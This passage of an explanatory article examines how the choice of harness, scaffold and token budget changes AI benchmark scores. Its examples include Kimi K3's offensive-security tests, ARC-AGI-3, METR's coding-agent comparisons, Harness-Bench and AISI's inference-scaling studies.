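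These objections cast doubt on the size of the gap more than on its direction. AISI expected only a slight underestimate, and K3 trailed the US models by 44 points on ExploitBench. The security company Irregular reached the same broad conclusion with different tests. It ran its own copy of K3 and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was much more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage scenarios in one of Irregular's test suites. But it had no confirmed successes on the hardest suite, and Irregular judged that the best closed models still had a clear advantage. Irregular didn't publish overall scores for the models, so its work can't confirm the size of that advantage.

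The Decoder suggests that the gap comes from K3's training. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain little about them, and K3 could have learned general programming without learning to attack software. This would explain why K3 does better on general tests than on these, and would mean that a better harness could close only part of the gap. But this explanation depends on an unproven accusation, and the joint tests weren't designed to check it.

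News coverage presented the result as broader than the tests could support. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) appeared under a subheading that called 32.2% K3's "overall score", but it was K3's score on ExploitBench, one benchmark on one piece of software.

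## Elicitation: whether one harness can show what each model can do

People who test several models may want to compare them under equal conditions, or to learn how well each can do under conditions that suit it. A company choosing a model for an agent it has built wants the equal comparison. A government worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most each model can do, because an attacker will use whatever scaffold works. Measuring that requires elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance.

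These questions can have different answers. Here are invented scores for two models, each with two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 64% |
| Model Y | 50% | 72% |

Each column is an equal test because both models use the same scaffold. But X leads by ten points with scaffold A, and Y leads by eight with scaffold B. A team that used only scaffold A would rank X higher and underestimate Y by at least 22 points, and could not detect this from its own results.

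### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The choice of harness also affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

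Extra reasoning didn't make up for the harness. Astra got its 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting, for about $26,000. With the adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% for about $23,000.

OpenAI objected to the Standard harness in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, while the harness discarded that reasoning and cut off old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. But a common interface isn't necessarily neutral, and one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

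By November, the choice of harness affected which model came first. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* puts Astra ahead, with 100% to Fable's 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's 100% came with a provider adapter. *Results* doesn't name Fable's harness, but it was presumably an adapter too, since Fable scored only 79% with the Standard harness. Both of the higher scores are so close to full marks that the benchmark can barely separate the models.

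ARC Prize has decided to report both kinds of score, with labels. It still defends the Standard harness, partly because it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

### How much the scaffold matters elsewhere

Changing the scaffold often makes much less difference than this. In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding agents would beat the general-purpose scaffolds it mainly uses, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, subagents propose and rate several possible actions before each step. A METR researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, both through Inspect, and compared their time horizons with earlier results for Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to a set level, often 50%.

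Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own scaffolds. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. These results don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because noise could hide a moderate difference. Preliminary results also suggested that Opus does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was probably compared with the better METR scaffold for its model.

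The transcripts suggest why the products had no advantage. Programmers usually check in on Claude Code and Codex during a task, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, realised that its solution wasn't very good and submitted it anyway.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, also found only modest differences in success rates. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, the gap between scaffolds ranged from 0 to 8 percentage points (four tasks), and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance.

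The difference in token use was far bigger. One scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens as another for each task it solved. Under a tight token cap, the scaffold that used more tokens would run out much sooner and score lower.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison of seven scaffolds and ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. It calls the scaffolds harnesses, but it kept the tasks, starting files and scoring the same. Automatic checks gave partial credit for each finished part of a task. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

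One weak scaffold, Nanobot, accounts for much of the smaller gaps. It had the lowest score with six of the ten models, and without it the gaps for the three OpenAI models shrink to about three points. OpenAI's models did no better in OpenAI's own product, Codex, which came fifth or sixth out of seven scaffolds with each of them. This fits METR's result. On a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media, however, Codex came first with two of the three OpenAI models. Gaps on those tasks were often larger. Kimi K3, for example, scored 28.1 with Codex and 72.7 with the OpenClaw scaffold.

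The general tasks also include a reversal like the one in the invented table. GPT-5.6 Luna beat Kimi K3 by 69.5 to 60.0 with Claude Code, but K3 led by 69.5 to 66.9 with OpenCode, another coding agent. Yao and colleagues ran each task only once per combination, so K3's small lead could be chance, but Luna's 9.5-point lead clearly depended on the scaffold.

### Why the results differ

The biggest gaps mostly appear when a scaffold lacks something the model relies on. Qwen scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose, which has no separate tool for reading text files. In the transcripts the researchers inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call tools that Goose didn't have, nearly always to read a file. Other models used the command line instead. Qwen also sometimes got the information it needed in Goose but didn't turn it into finished work, so the missing tool was only part of the problem.

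In ARC-AGI-3, the model lost access to its earlier reasoning, which matters a lot in a long game whose rules the player has to discover. AISI's trouble with o1's tool calls in 2024 was probably a similar mismatch between model and scaffold. When two scaffolds both give a model what it needs, its scores usually differ by a few points.

The researchers also handled faults differently. METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the commercial products did unusually badly, and corrected scores where its own code had rejected right answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. Yao and colleagues left each product's own tools and error handling in place to learn how the products perform as they are. Their results therefore include mismatches that an evaluator seeking a model's best performance would fix.

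The gap between scaffolds also depends on the measure. For GLM-5.3, it was 8.5 points in average score but 13.5 points in the share of tasks completed in full. If an agent does most of a task but leaves out one required file, its average score drops only a little, but the task doesn't count as completed.

### Why an equal budget can be an unequal test

A shared harness normally includes a shared token budget. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. The effect on AISI's cybersecurity tasks was larger. At 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of solving tasks that take a skilled human about two hours. At 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of solving tasks that take about 14 hours.

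Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, even in the successful run that uses the fewest. Suppose two models can both solve every one-hour task, but only the newer one can solve ten-hour tasks, which take it 20 million tokens each. The two models get the same score with a cap of 5 million tokens, but the newer one is well ahead with a cap of 50 million.

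AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets, so the choice of budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Among models from the past year, the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Models from different companies can also respond differently to the same cap. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to judge scientific ideas, raised its cap from 15 messages to 50. Claude models gained the most, while GPT models levelled off earlier. A token isn't a constant unit either, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

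The technical paper gives a more mixed picture than AISI's summary. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, using one ReAct scaffold in Inspect. Each agent had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens and could submit up to 999 answers, and long conversations were compacted. The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests.

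On the software benchmarks, raising the token budget beyond the largest that other evaluators typically use added only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. This is consistent with the 25%, because published tests of these benchmarks already allow up to about 7 million and 16 million tokens respectively. Most of the gain from 1 million to 10 million therefore lies within budgets that some evaluators already use, though an evaluator who stops at 1 million would miss it.

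Token budgets mattered more on some other benchmarks. Going past the usual limit added about 12 points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, though gains varied widely between models. It added almost nothing on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

These gains come partly from the scoring. On most benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the harness also told the agent whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give such feedback, and may not know which of the agent's answers to use. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last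 submission in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The higher scores are therefore better evidence of what a model can find than of what a user would get.

### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to give every model the same fixed scaffold and state that the scores apply to each model with that scaffold. This works well for tracking changes over time, provided that the scaffold suits all the models, but it can also produce odd rankings. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness. On a test of customer service for an online shop, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% in the original harness to 28.7% in the shared one, while the score of the older, weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The transcripts suggest that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. Although both models ran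 under the same conditions, few people would conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo is more capable.

Evaluators could instead find the best scaffold for each model. But then a score also depends on how hard someone worked on that model's scaffold, and a company will probably work harder on the scaffold for its own model than on one for a rival's. Also, if a team tries seven scaffolds and reports only the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck.

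Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and testing it on others. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over one shared scaffold, and average scores hardly changed. So on ordinary work tasks, a well-chosen shared scaffold loses little performance. On ARC-AGI-3, the loss was about 30 points or more for OpenAI's models, and an evaluator can't always know in advance whether the loss on a given test will be small or large.

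AISI standardises how researchers tune an agent but leaves the agent's design open. It offered a bounty for agent scaffolds in November 2024, which suggests it didn't think one scaffold was enough. In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a checklist for its research teams. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix serious failures, try a range of prompts and report what didn't work. They should also keep tuning tasks separate from test tasks.

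AISI wants this effort because it fears underestimating dangerous abilities. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But it describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Two careful teams could therefore follow the same checklist and end up with different agents and different scores.

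A third option is to run every model with several scaffolds in one framework. Inspect's two agent bridges make this practical. This is expensive, though. Yao and colleagues needed 20,454 runs even with one attempt per task. Readers also get several scores per model and have to decide which one matters.

Still, testing with a second scaffold can reveal faults, even on a small sample of tasks. If a model scores 26 with one scaffold and 65 with another, the team should read the transcripts before publishing either score. Close scores offer some reassurance, although both scaffolds could share a flaw.

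For budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows how the score rises with the number of tokens, and comparing models at matched points on it. They calculate the curve as

S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The last term is 1 if the agent reached that score within t tokens and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 500,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The agent's score is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million.

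One set of long runs therefore provides the scores for every smaller budget. This assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would work the same way, which may not be true if it is told its limit. METR worried that agents with too few tokens might rush to submit whatever they had.

A single long run isn't very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points, so each additional point costs more than the last. AISI is looking for ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs and to identify the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks.

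However, a curve may level off because the model has reached its limit or because a bad scaffold is losing information the model needs. On ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator who raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort but kept the Standard harness would have put the model's limit far too low.
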